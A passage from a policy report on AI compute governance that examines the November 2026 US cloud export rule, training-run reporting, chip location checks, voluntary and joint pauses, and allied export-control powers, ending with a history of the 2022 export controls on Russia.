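Now suppose the operator tells the seller that the chips are for local customers, then rents them to the subsidiary six months later. If the seller had no reason to suspect this, the operator is responsible for getting a licence before the rental, because US regulations treat a change of use or user inside a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder who took no part in the original sale, so buying the chips second-hand would not avoid the requirement. Building them into a foreign-made system would not avoid it either, because the new rule removes the exception that often frees foreign products with only a small share of American content from US controls.

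If the operator was already serving the subsidiary before 19 November, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it doesn't, it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains disputable claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements, so an operator might hesitate to describe its past business in an application.

Small changes to the facts alter the result:

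| Change to the case | What US rules then require |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary buys the chips itself | The seller needs a licence, as it has since November 2023 |
| The operator is American-owned | No licence merely to ship to Malaysia, if the reports are filed; a licence is still needed to serve the subsidiary |
| The subsidiary rents 500 chips already in Johor, and the site has no other Chinese customers | No licence |
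| The subsidiary uses chips already in Johor only to recommend products to shoppers | No licence |
| The data centre is in Japan | No licence merely to ship to Japan; a licence is still needed to serve the subsidiary |

### If the host country has no matching rule

Without a Malaysian rule, the operator breaks no Malaysian law by serving the subsidiary. American officials can fine the operator, put it on the Entity List or cut off its supply of new chips. They cannot enter the building in Johor and inspect the customer records without Malaysia's permission, and they cannot ask a Malaysian court to disconnect the tenant for breaking an American rule. Even an operator that wants to comply may have trouble, because its contract might not let it end the service because of a foreign regulation.

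In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, but this rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented remotely. To match the American rule, Malaysia would have to regulate cloud services, for instance by requiring data centres to get a permit before they supply large amounts of computing to foreign-owned customers. Many allies would also have to check whether their export laws cover services.

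Washington can still do a lot through the supply chain alone. Within about two weeks of the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That total comes from a single firm and includes deals that were only delayed, but it suggests that companies that depend on Nvidia respond quickly.

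This pressure works best on an operator that wants to keep growing. One that already has all the chips it needs, or whose owners plan to close it within a year, has less to lose. BIS has therefore also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion. The rule lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system as possible consequences. Using those threats against a country whose inspectors Washington needs would risk losing that country's cooperation.

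The rule could also make a later slowdown harder to verify. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and use overseas data centres mainly to run them. Training at home would still limit the computing power available to them, because China has fewer advanced chips there. But allied inspectors might be able to get access to a training cluster in Johor, and they could not expect that in China.

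### Reporting large training runs

The cloud rule does not restrict what American companies do with their own chips. Governments would need rules on training itself to do that, and the mildest such rule is a duty to report large runs. An ally would have to set a threshold, require developers to notify an agency before or soon after crossing it, and give the agency power to demand records. It would also have to protect any trade secrets in the reports.

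In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. BIS proposed quarterly reports the following year, but President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became final. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Act is aimed at companies that put models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, even if that model is speeding up AI development.

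An inspector can check a report with fairly simple arithmetic. The number of operations is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the length of the run. For example, 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would take about 146 days to reach 10^26 operations. If a company owned that many chips, bought enough electricity to run them for five months and declared nothing, the inspector would have good reason to ask how it had used them. The estimate is rough because achieved speed varies a lot, but it would reveal a large false declaration.

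A developer could avoid the duty by moving the run to a subsidiary in a country that doesn't impose it. Allies could prevent this by applying the duty to the whole corporate group, as the November rule does by basing its test on a customer's ultimate parent. It is harder to stop a developer from keeping every run below the threshold by building on an existing model or training on another model's outputs. Automated research might never involve a reportable run, since it consists largely of small experiments and AI agents that write and test code. Allies worried about acceleration would learn more if companies reported how they divided all their compute among training, research and serving customers.

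### Checking customers and locating chips

A duty to identify customers would have to cover every sizeable cloud provider in the country, including resellers and local firms that own their chips. The 2024 American proposal would not have covered many of these providers. Allies would need to agree on how much compute triggers a check and how far up a customer's chain of owners a provider must look. Providers would need an exception in privacy law to share their findings with foreign agencies.

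Inspectors would then compare customer files with payment records and company registers to check whether accounts with different names belonged to the same group. A tenant could respond by renting through a shell company, through a reseller that signs the contract on its behalf, or in a country without the duty. If thresholds differed widely between allies, the main effect would therefore be to push developers to rent where the threshold is higher.

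To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known site sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A computer in Singapore could not receive a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. A dishonest operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key.

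The United States could pass most of the necessary laws, because American companies design most of the chips and could make the check a condition of sale. An ally would have to let the trusted computers operate on its territory, require data centres to keep the function switched on, and send someone to inspect any chip that stopped responding. Inspectors would have to check chips made without a suitable key by hand.

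Location checks would not have helped with the Malaysian tenant, because every chip in that case is where its owner says it is. Only the customer records show who is using the chips. A developer who expected location checks could rent chips that pass them.

### Caps and pauses

A cap limits how much compute a developer may use for a given purpose, while a pause stops the activity for a time. To impose either, an ally would have to pass a law or find an existing power that lets officials forbid otherwise legal work. The law would have to define the forbidden work, say who can grant exceptions for safety research, and set penalties large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also need a condition for ending a pause, or companies would expect the pause to become permanent and fight it harder.

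Defining a training run is difficult because inspectors have to tell training from other uses. Pretraining is relatively easy to recognise, since thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers for a grader, which uses the chips in a similar way to serving customers. The chip activity of AI agents doing research is even more similar. Officials would need access to software and job records as well as power meters, and probably to staff who could explain them.

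A company under a cap in one country could move the work to its data centres in another. The November rule makes this fairly easy for American firms, since they can ship chips to Malaysia without a licence if they file the required reports. Those reports might help, though, by giving Washington a partial record of American companies' chips abroad. The United States could order its companies to stop everywhere, but it would need host governments to let inspectors confirm that the companies had stopped.

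On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a small voluntary pause at Anthropic, which had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale research continued. In a December response to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay.

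Even without a forecasting model, a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers are still working and can use the large run's chips for other work in the meantime, and because OpenAI and Google have not agreed to wait.

When the leading companies are close together, a pause by one of them achieves very little, but the same pause by all of them could achieve a lot. The effect of a joint pause therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the two or three days by the number of companies. Suppose, for illustration, that one company would reach a dangerous capability on day 300 and its nearest rival on day 303. If only the first company stops all its work for 42 days, the rival still gets there on day 303, and the delay is three days. If both stop, the delay is 42 days.

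A joint pause would delay AI development by close to its full length only if it stopped research as well as large training runs. If every company copied Anthropic's version, they would keep running experiments and receiving new chips, and could resume large training runs in January with better methods and larger clusters. Allies would therefore lose much of the delay if they limited the pause to pretraining because it was the easiest activity to inspect.

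The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A pause that covered only the United States and its allies could therefore delay dangerous capabilities by about a year at most, unless China also slowed down or the allies used that year to reduce China's access to compute.

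## Checking what each ally's law allows

Every major chip-producing ally can require a licence for a new type of chip or chipmaking machine, and some could do it within days. Most have much weaker powers over sales to a named Chinese company, or over their own engineers who go to work for one.

Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), the CSIS study mentioned earlier, is the most thorough comparison of allied law. It covers the law as of March 2025 and leaves out Britain. The most important changes since then have been in the European Union and Taiwan.

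### Four kinds of power

Allen and Goldston sort export controls into four kinds: controls on listed items, end users, end uses and services. Controls on services restrict what a person or company may do for a foreign customer, even if no controlled item changes hands. An American engineer who advises a Chinese chip factory may export nothing, especially if the factory runs on Chinese machines, but since October 2022 has needed a US licence if the factory makes advanced chips.

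Allied controls on end uses and services cover little beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and certain military uses. Governments took these controls from agreements meant to stop those weapons from spreading. The EU and its member states have no end-user controls in their export law. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do, but can use them on fewer grounds than the United States can use its Entity List.

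Part of this gap comes from how governments read their laws. The American services rule had also dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction until BIS announced in October 2022 that helping China make advanced chips "could involve 'support'" for such weapons. EU members have a similar clause but don't apply it to chips, which Allen and Goldston call a political choice. Allied officials told the pair that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers for restrictions they had previously thought would need new laws. An ally's claim that its law forbids a measure is therefore worth checking. But exporters can challenge a stretched reading in court, so a government that expects to rely on one should have its lawyers test it first.

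### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is slow

Most allied control lists start from the common list that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, has kept since 1996. That list covers weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Members can add an item only by consensus, and usually only once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that adding an item can take up to three years, even in favourable conditions. Each government then has to write the change into its own law.

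Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and has repeatedly vetoed adding new technologies, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. China is not a member and has no veto, but members agreed in the founding document not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states. A control written only for China would break that rule even if Russia agreed to it.

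Wassenaar's members still make some decisions together. The EU's latest list update includes changes they agreed in 2025, according to *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Those changes became EU law on 20 November 2026, at least ten months later. If a warning gave allies less than a year, controls agreed through Wassenaar could become EU law too late, even with Russia's consent.

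### Matching national lists since 2024

Some members get round the veto with an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one". They agree on a technical description without Russia, and each government then adds it to its national control list. During 2024 France, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands all adopted such controls, mainly on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and industrial 3D printing.

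The United States issued its version in September 2024 and added an incentive for allies to match it. The American controls applied to nearly every destination, so exporters would have needed licences even for sales to close allies. BIS therefore created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets an American company ship a listed item without a licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on that item. BIS decides which countries qualify and for which items, so an ally benefits only once American officials have accepted its rule.

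The method needs no treaty, and each government still decides its own licence applications. But it has been slow. France published its list in February 2024 and the Netherlands did not announce its own until October, although both had the legal power throughout. The American exception also excludes AI chips, which come under separate and stricter rules. After a warning, allies could use the same method for chips, but they would first have to agree on a new technical description, and the United States would have to decide whether to waive its own licences in return.

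### The European Union

The EU sets a common list of controlled items, and national governments issue the licences. Every member state must require a licence for items on the list, which is an annex to the Dual-Use Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The European Commission can amend the list by delegated act, a regulation it adopts by itself but which the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers can block, normally within two months. The Commission may add only items that member states have committed to control through international arrangements.

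For years this meant waiting for consensus at Wassenaar. Allen and Goldston quote the Commission's admission that it "does not have the necessary legal provisions" for uniform EU controls. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* took a broader view of what counts as a commitment, including promises that member states made within Wassenaar on items that never reached Wassenaar's list. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the resulting EU list was the first to contain items that the international regimes had not agreed on.

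The Commission repeated the method in 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by a trade-software company, reports that the update of 20 November added more types of integrated circuit, along with equipment for EUV lithography and for depositing ruthenium and molybdenum. CSIS's conclusion that the EU cannot require controls on chip technology is therefore out of date. But the Commission still can't act on its own judgement, because the member states have to make the promise first.

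Past updates give a fair idea of how long the EU takes to change its list of controlled items. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven delegated acts between 2021 and 2025. The six that changed the list took 63 to 91 days from adoption to publication, mainly because Parliament and the Council had time to object. The Commission had consulted national experts on the 2025 list on 12 June, 156 days before that list took effect.

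The seventh act took one day from adoption to publication. On 3 May 2022 the Commission removed Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which are standing permissions to send certain goods to low-risk destinations, and it published the change on 4 May. It used an urgent procedure that the regulation allows for removing a destination but not for adding an item. The one-day figure leaves out most of the delay, because the Commission adopted the act ten weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

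A member state that needs to act quickly can use Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation to control an unlisted item on its own, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other members and give its reasons (Steptoe, *Revised EU dual-use regulation to enter into force*). Once the Commission has published the national list, Article 10 allows other members to require licences for the same items. In July 2026 the Commission published lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Finland's list covers graphics processors (GPUs) and Google-style tensor processors (TPUs), the two main types of AI chip.

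Any EU government can already require a licence for an AI chip on Finland's list without writing its own list. This is probably the quickest way for an EU member without its own chip control to stop a suspicious shipment. It is less useful as a general ban, because the authorities must first tell the exporter that the goods may be intended for a use that threatens public security. A government that doesn't want to act can also ignore Finland's list.

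EU law also has a catch-all control for unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or the authorities tell it, that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported weapons. Fifteen member states also require a licence if the exporter has grounds for suspicion, and Belgium does so in two of its regions. Germany, France and the Netherlands do not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Training a language model at a commercial laboratory in China would normally fall outside all three uses.

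The EU cannot make a member state refuse an export licence. It does not process applications or prosecute violations, and a member state could in theory approve every sale of a listed item.

### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch government can act very quickly. Article 9 of the Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 lets the trade minister add items by ministerial regulation, without a vote in parliament. On 6 September 2024 the government announced that ASML would need Dutch licences for more of its older lithography machines, and the rule took effect the next day. This was an easy case, because ASML already needed American licences for those machines. The next extension, announced on 15 January 2025, gave exporters 11 weeks' notice. The 2023 controls took much longer, mainly for diplomatic reasons.

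Dutch controls apply to every destination outside the EU, but the minister considers each application separately and can refuse a Chinese factory while approving a Japanese one. Allen and Goldston think allies should write controls specifically for China, because Chinese military buyers can otherwise buy through civilian firms, as they did under American rules before 2022. The Dutch minister can refuse those civilian firms too. The Dutch approach also gives Beijing slightly less of a pretext to retaliate, although China still objected to the January 2025 controls.

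Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows restrictions that protect essential security interests, public order or foreign relations. The federal government adds items through an ordinance, as it did in July 2024 for wafer inspection and dry etching equipment. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany could single out a country only through sanctions. But Section 6 of the act lets the economy ministry block an individual transaction that endangers German security, if the foreign and finance ministries agree. The order takes effect at once and expires after six months unless an ordinance replaces it.

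This power could matter for lithography parts. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and that Berlin was reluctant. Germany could probably have blocked at least a single shipment if it had accepted the American view of the danger. A broad control would have been harder to run. Germany planned to give its export-control office little more than half as much in 2025 as the $222.4 million BIS had in 2024, and critics already considered BIS short of staff and modern software.

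### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can add items that no international regime has listed if their export would harm international peace and security. METI used this power in 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the controls took effect about four months after they were announced.

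Japan can move faster when an item is already on its list. On 1 July 2019, METI announced a licence requirement for chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, which took effect three days later. Exporters could previously cover many shipments with one licence. Japan can therefore treat a single country more strictly without writing a new list, even though ministers said the 2023 controls were not aimed at any particular country.

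METI's end-user list covers organisations that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and METI added 42 organisations to it in January 2025. In October 2025 Japan also tightened its rules on unlisted goods, including some chips, that could end up in conventional weapons. Neither change gives METI a clear power to restrict a Chinese company simply because it trains advanced AI models.

Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the trade ministry to list only items that the international regimes had agreed to control. An amendment now also allows controls based on "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which the ministry can add by public notice, without a new law each time. The wording suggests that South Korea needs an agreement with other countries first, which would make it easier for it to follow a coalition than to lead one. By March 2025, it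 had not used the amended law to join the Dutch and Japanese controls on chip technology.

South Korea has a separate law to prevent the theft of industrial technology. Companies need government approval to export any of 76 national core technologies, and foreign investors need approval to buy into firms that hold them. The government has used this law to stop transfers to China that had no direct connection to weapons. The law could therefore cover some know-how that export-control law does not, at least when a Korean company owns it.

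Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar but adopts its control list by copying the EU's. Under Article 13 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, the International Trade Administration can also restrict exports to particular destinations and companies. Exports of 12 categories of wafer-making equipment to China need special permission, and Taiwan is the only ally in the CSIS study with this kind of China-specific control. CSIS also reported that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under end-user controls, but Taiwan has since added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list, in June 2025. Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to send either company controlled high-tech goods.

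### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU system and now keeps its own control list. The Export Control Act 2002 allows ministers to restrict exports, technology transfers, technical assistance and trade between other countries. They do this by order, without a new act of Parliament. By convention they publish an order at least 21 days before it takes effect, but they can shorten this period in an emergency if they explain why. Britain announced its national controls on quantum computers and chip technology in March 2024 and brought them into force on 1 April.

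Since 2022, British officials have been able to stop unlisted goods bound for China's armed forces, police or security services by informing the exporter. Britain has no general equivalent of the US Entity List for commercial AI companies, and it uses its power over technical assistance mainly against weapons of mass destruction. It can impose sanctions more easily than EU members can. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, ministers can restrict trade for national security or to further a foreign policy objective. The restrictions can start immediately, but lapse if Parliament doesn't approve them within 28 sitting days.

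The table gives the fastest route under export-control law once a government has decided to act. It leaves out the time needed to reach that decision and to draft the technical description.

| Ally | Main statute | Who can act | Fastest route into force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Dual-Use Regulation, 2021 | Commission, once member states have made a commitment | About nine weeks from adoption for new items | Cannot name a company or make a member refuse a licence |
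| Netherlands | Strategic Goods Decree, 2008; Strategic Services Act, 2011 | Trade minister | One day, in September 2024 | No end-user list; services only for military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Act and Ordinance, 2013 | Federal government; economy ministry for a single deal | Immediate for a single deal; otherwise once the ordinance is published | No end-user list; officials say country-specific controls need sanctions |
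| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, 1949 | METI | Three days for a listed item in 2019; about four months for new items in 2023 | End-user list limited to weapons concerns |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, 1987 | Trade ministry, by public notice | Probably weeks; untested for chip technology as of March 2025 | Seems to need an international agreement first; end-user list follows UN sanctions |
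| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act, 1993 | International Trade Administration | On publication, for adding a company | No services control in export law |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Act, 2002 | Business and trade secretary | About three weeks; less in an emergency | No general end-user list for commercial firms |

### Why a warning may not open the sanctions route

EU sanctions can do most of what EU export-control law cannot. They can target a country, a company or a person, and they can cover services. They bind EU citizens wherever they live and take effect as soon as the EU publishes them. The EU relied on sanctions for its main trade restrictions against Russia in 2022.

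The Dual-Use Regulation is part of trade policy, where the EU can legislate by majority. Sanctions are part of foreign policy and need the agreement of all 27 member governments. A single member can therefore block sanctions, although it could not have stopped the Netherlands from controlling lithography machines under Article 9 of the regulation.

Ministers would also need a reason to impose sanctions. After the invasion of Ukraine, the reason was obvious. A warning of AI acceleration would be about a technology advancing too fast, mostly at American companies, rather than any wrongdoing by China, which could fairly point out that its laboratories were behind. Some EU governments might accept that a powerful technology in Chinese hands was enough of a threat to justify sanctions, but the EU has no agreed position on China, as Calcara and Meyers (2026) point out in *Transatlantic cooperation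 on AI and national security*.

The route would be more promising if the warning came with evidence of misconduct. The EU has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks since 2019 and has used it against Chinese targets. If a Chinese company had stolen the weights of an American model, or used AI to attack European networks, member states could freeze its assets, which would also stop EU firms from supplying it with goods. They would still have to agree unanimously and have enough evidence to defend the decision in the EU's courts. Evidence of this kind would justify action against the companies involved, but hardly a ban on selling chips to all of China.

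### Gaps to close before a warning

Services are the most urgent gap. When the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023, the former US export-control official Kevin Wolf told the Senate that their citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Their companies could also sell China items and services that American competitors could not, including those for making chipmaking machines. Allies can limit some of this help by controlling the goods it requires. For example, the Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for some machines already in China. Controls on goods don't work when an engineer brings only knowledge.

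Allies would face the same problem with cloud access. Their controls on services deal mainly with technical assistance, such as repair, training and advice, and with certain harmful uses. A government might persuade a court that renting out chips is a technical service, but it would still have to show that the customer was working on weapons or another prohibited use. A clear rule would name large-scale computing as a controlled service and set a threshold, as the American rule of November 2026 does for the chips in a data centre. None of these export laws would allow a government to limit a domestic training run, because nothing leaves the country.

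The end-user gap is probably easier to close. A government needs the power to list a company because its work threatens national security, even if no one can link the company to a particular weapon. Taiwan has already listed Huawei and SMIC. Japan could broaden the grounds for its existing list, while the EU would have to create one. If allies also shared evidence about the companies they listed, a firm blocked in one country would find it harder to buy the same goods in another.

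The EU has an opportunity to make these changes but is unlikely to make them quickly. In July 2026 the Commission opened a 12-week consultation on whether the Dual-Use Regulation still works, and said new security threats might require changes, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The consultation closed in October. The last reform began with a review in 2011 and became law in 2021. Even if the next one took a quarter of that time, a government that proposed it only after a warning would wait more than two years for the new powers.

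Allies could cover services sooner by reading their existing laws more broadly, as BIS did in 2022. They would have to argue that advanced chips or AI models contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Evidence that a model could help someone design a pathogen would support this argument much better than evidence that AI was speeding up software research. Officials could prepare the legal case now and decide later whether to use it.

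Allies need more explicit rules on support that their nationals provide abroad. Within a week of the American controls of October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, while colleagues of other nationalities could continue where the goods themselves needed no licence. An allied rule would have to apply to citizens wherever they worked and give those already employed in China time to leave or apply for a licence. It should also cover people who work remotely, since travel checks cannot stop them. Allen and Goldston cite a Taiwanese study which found that the Chinese company Bitmain had obtained help with controlled AI chips from engineers working for it remotely from Taiwan, despite Taiwan's strict checks on travel to China.

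## How the 2022 export controls on Russia were assembled in days

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States imposed broad export controls the same day, the European Union followed two days later, and by the end of March Washington counted 33 partner governments. Allies have probably never imposed joint technology controls faster, but they had done much of the work before the invasion.

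### Three months of preparation

Russian troops had been massing near Ukraine since the previous autumn, which gave Western governments about three months to prepare. In December 2021 EU leaders warned that another attack would have "massive consequences and severe costs". EU ministers repeated the warning on 24 January, according to the preamble of *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (Council of the European Union, 2022). Member states were already consulting on penalties by then. An EU diplomat described a possible export ban in a January interview, according to *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022), an Associated Press account of the talks.

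In February, American officials met their counterparts in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin to negotiate the details, often for six hours at a time. They asked European governments to make their companies give up several billion dollars a year in sales to Russia, and the Europeans balked at some of the items. When the talks stalled, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo phoned her counterparts and told them that once people were dying in Ukraine, "you're not going to want to be a holdout".

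*Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Rozman Kendler, 2022), a speech from the fifth week of the war, describes the same trips. Rozman Kendler and colleagues from the Treasury toured the four capitals, and her deputy, Matt Borman, then spent a week in Brussels settling the remaining issues. They negotiated remotely with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

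South Korea's president announced only on 24 February, the day Russia invaded, that his country meant to join the sanctions, so Boak's report that everyone signed on before the invasion can't be right about South Korea. WorldECR's *World ramps up sanctions as Putin's onslaught on Ukraine begins* (2022) reports that Japan had told Washington it planned parallel action but had published no details by 25 February.

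The docket number of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Russia rule, 220215-0048, suggests an early start. If the first six digits are a date, as they appear to be in the bureau's other rules, the file goes back to 15 February, nine days before the invasion.

American and EU officials almost certainly exchanged drafts before publishing their lists of Russian military buyers. On 24 February, the US Bureau of Industry and Security put 47 Russian organisations on its Entity List. All 47 appear in the EU regulation published the next day, nearly all in the same order. The EU could have copied 45 of the names from an older public American list, but the other two, both working on quantum technology, were new to the American lists.

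Those officials also knew each other. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council had set up a working group on export controls at its first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, and the two sides held a joint event for exporters that October. Takayama (2022), in *International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, quotes the European Commission's Valdis Dombrovskis as saying that the response would not have been "as fast and smooth" without the trust the council had built. Dombrovskis had reason to praise an EU project, but the dates fit his account. Japan and the United States had agreed on a commercial and industrial partnership in November 2021, but Takayama found it unclear whether this included a dedicated export control group. Japan's main ban took effect almost three weeks after Europe's, though its legal procedure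 may explain some of that gap.

### What took legal force, and when

*Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on the day of the invasion, a week before the Federal Register printed it. BIS did not have to ask for public comments first, because the rule concerned foreign affairs. Exporters needed a licence to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories of the US control list, from electronics and computers to ships and aircraft. Many of these items, including ordinary parts for civil aircraft, had not needed a licence before. BIS would refuse almost every application, with exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid.

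Also on 24 February, the government of the Belgian region of Flanders suspended every current licence for exports to Russia. It could do this without a new list of controlled goods, but the suspension only stopped sales that already required a licence, and much of what the Russian army wanted didn't need one.

The EU's regulation came into force on 26 February. Since 2014 the EU had banned sales of dual-use goods to Russia's armed forces, and it now extended the ban to every buyer in Russia, with some exceptions for civilian purposes. It also banned a long list of less advanced technology, with thresholds low enough to include any microprocessor with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, which home computers passed in the early 1990s. Exporters had until the end of April to apply for permission to complete contracts signed before 26 February.

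Britain followed on 1 March with the *Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2022*, which also banned dual-use exports to Russia regardless of the buyer and added a new class of "critical-industry" goods.

Japan took longer. It announced its restrictions on 25 February, which is the date Takayama gives for the restrictions themselves. The cabinet approved the first measures on 26 February and widened them three times by 8 March, and the amended export order took effect on 18 March, according to the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *Japan’s Economic Sanctions against Russia* (2022). The order covered more than 250 high-technology products, as Janes' *Ukraine conflict* reports. Some narrower sanctions had applied earlier.

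| Government | What took effect | Date in 2022 | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence requirement for most advanced technology, with near-automatic refusal | 24 February | 0 |
| European Union | Ban on dual-use goods and a further list of technology | 26 February | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Ban on dual-use and "critical-industry" goods | 1 March | 5 |
| South Korea | Exemption from the US rules on foreign-made goods, in return for its own controls | 4 March | 8 |
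| Japan | Ban on more than 250 products | 18 March | 22 |
| United States | Deadline for foreign firms to comply with the rules on goods made abroad | 26 March | 30 |
| Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | US announcement that they had joined | 8 April | 43 |

The 33 partners that Rozman Kendler counted on 30 March were the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Four more joined in April, bringing the coalition to 38 members, including the United States. Takayama notes that this was already more than the 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which governments had been building since the 1980s.

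These governments matched each other's lists and also agreed to refuse licences for controlled goods bound for Russia. The older international regimes leave that choice to each member. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told a British parliamentary inquiry that allies had not cooperated this closely since the end of the Cold War. His evidence was published by CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University.

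### How the exemption drew governments in

The American measure also applied to goods made abroad with US technology, through two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covered goods in controlled categories bound for anywhere in Russia. The other covered nearly all goods, controlled or not, bound for 49 Russian military organisations. Washington would normally refuse a licence under either rule.

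BIS exempted goods made in countries that it judged "committed to implementing substantially similar export controls". It published a list of those countries, which could receive full or partial exemptions. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *United States Responds to the Crisis in Ukraine with Additional Sanctions* (2022) reports that the first 32 countries all received full ones. Their governments would license exports to Russia from their own factories. BIS also relaxed the way it counted minor American components in goods shipped from those countries. Goods made in the United States still needed an American licence, wherever they were shipped from.

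A government could qualify for the exemption before finishing its own controls. According to the rule, some countries on the list had only committed to adopting them. Japan was therefore exempt from 24 February, although its main ban did not start until 18 March. This brought governments into the coalition quickly, but Washington had to rely on their promises. Governments that broke those promises risked losing the exemption, since BIS could remove a country from the list as easily as it had added it.

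The 30-day delay before foreign firms had to comply probably helped as well. Gibson Dunn expected many companies to need far longer than that to work out whether their products were covered. Governments that had not yet joined could largely spare their exporters this problem by joining before 26 March.

Rozman Kendler said that the exemption also answered complaints from business. In 2021 companies had told American and European officials that the reach of US rules into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. They had reason to complain, because in 2020 the US government had applied a rule of this kind to Huawei's foreign suppliers, which strained relations with the EU. The exemption also saved BIS work. The agency expected the whole Russia rule to bring in 2,445 extra licence applications a year, about 2,000 of them for goods made abroad, and would presumably have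 received many more without the exemption.

The EU regulation included a similar idea. It defined a "partner country" as one with substantially equivalent controls, and let member states license some civilian sales to partner countries' companies in Russia. The American rule made a comparable allowance for the Russian subsidiaries of allied firms. Governments could therefore join without forcing their companies to abandon factories in Russia immediately.

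### A South Korean exporter before and after 4 March

Suppose a South Korean company was using American design software to make laser sensors, which it sold to a machine builder in Yekaterinburg. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so after 24 February the company had to find out whether its software, or any important machine in its factory, fell into the categories covered by the American rules. If so, and if the sensor itself was a controlled item, the company would need a BIS licence to keep selling it to the Russian buyer, and BIS would almost certainly refuse.

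The controls affected other Korean exporters less. Kim (2022) reported in *The Korea Times* that phones, cars and washing machines needed no American licence unless they were for military use. A Korean company needed a licence to supply controlled goods to its wholly owned factory in Russia, but BIS would consider the application case by case.

The South Korean government meanwhile tried to get the whole country exempted. On 28 February it decided to restrict exports of goods on the international control lists and to study the wider American list, which included ordinary semiconductors. On 3 March the trade ministry disclosed that American officials still insisted on stricter controls (Lee, *Ministry of Industry Discloses US Commerce Department's Position*). Later that day in Washington, Korean and American officials agreed on an exemption, and South Korea promised to add further controls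 (Lee 2022, *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries*). BIS issued the rule on 4 March.

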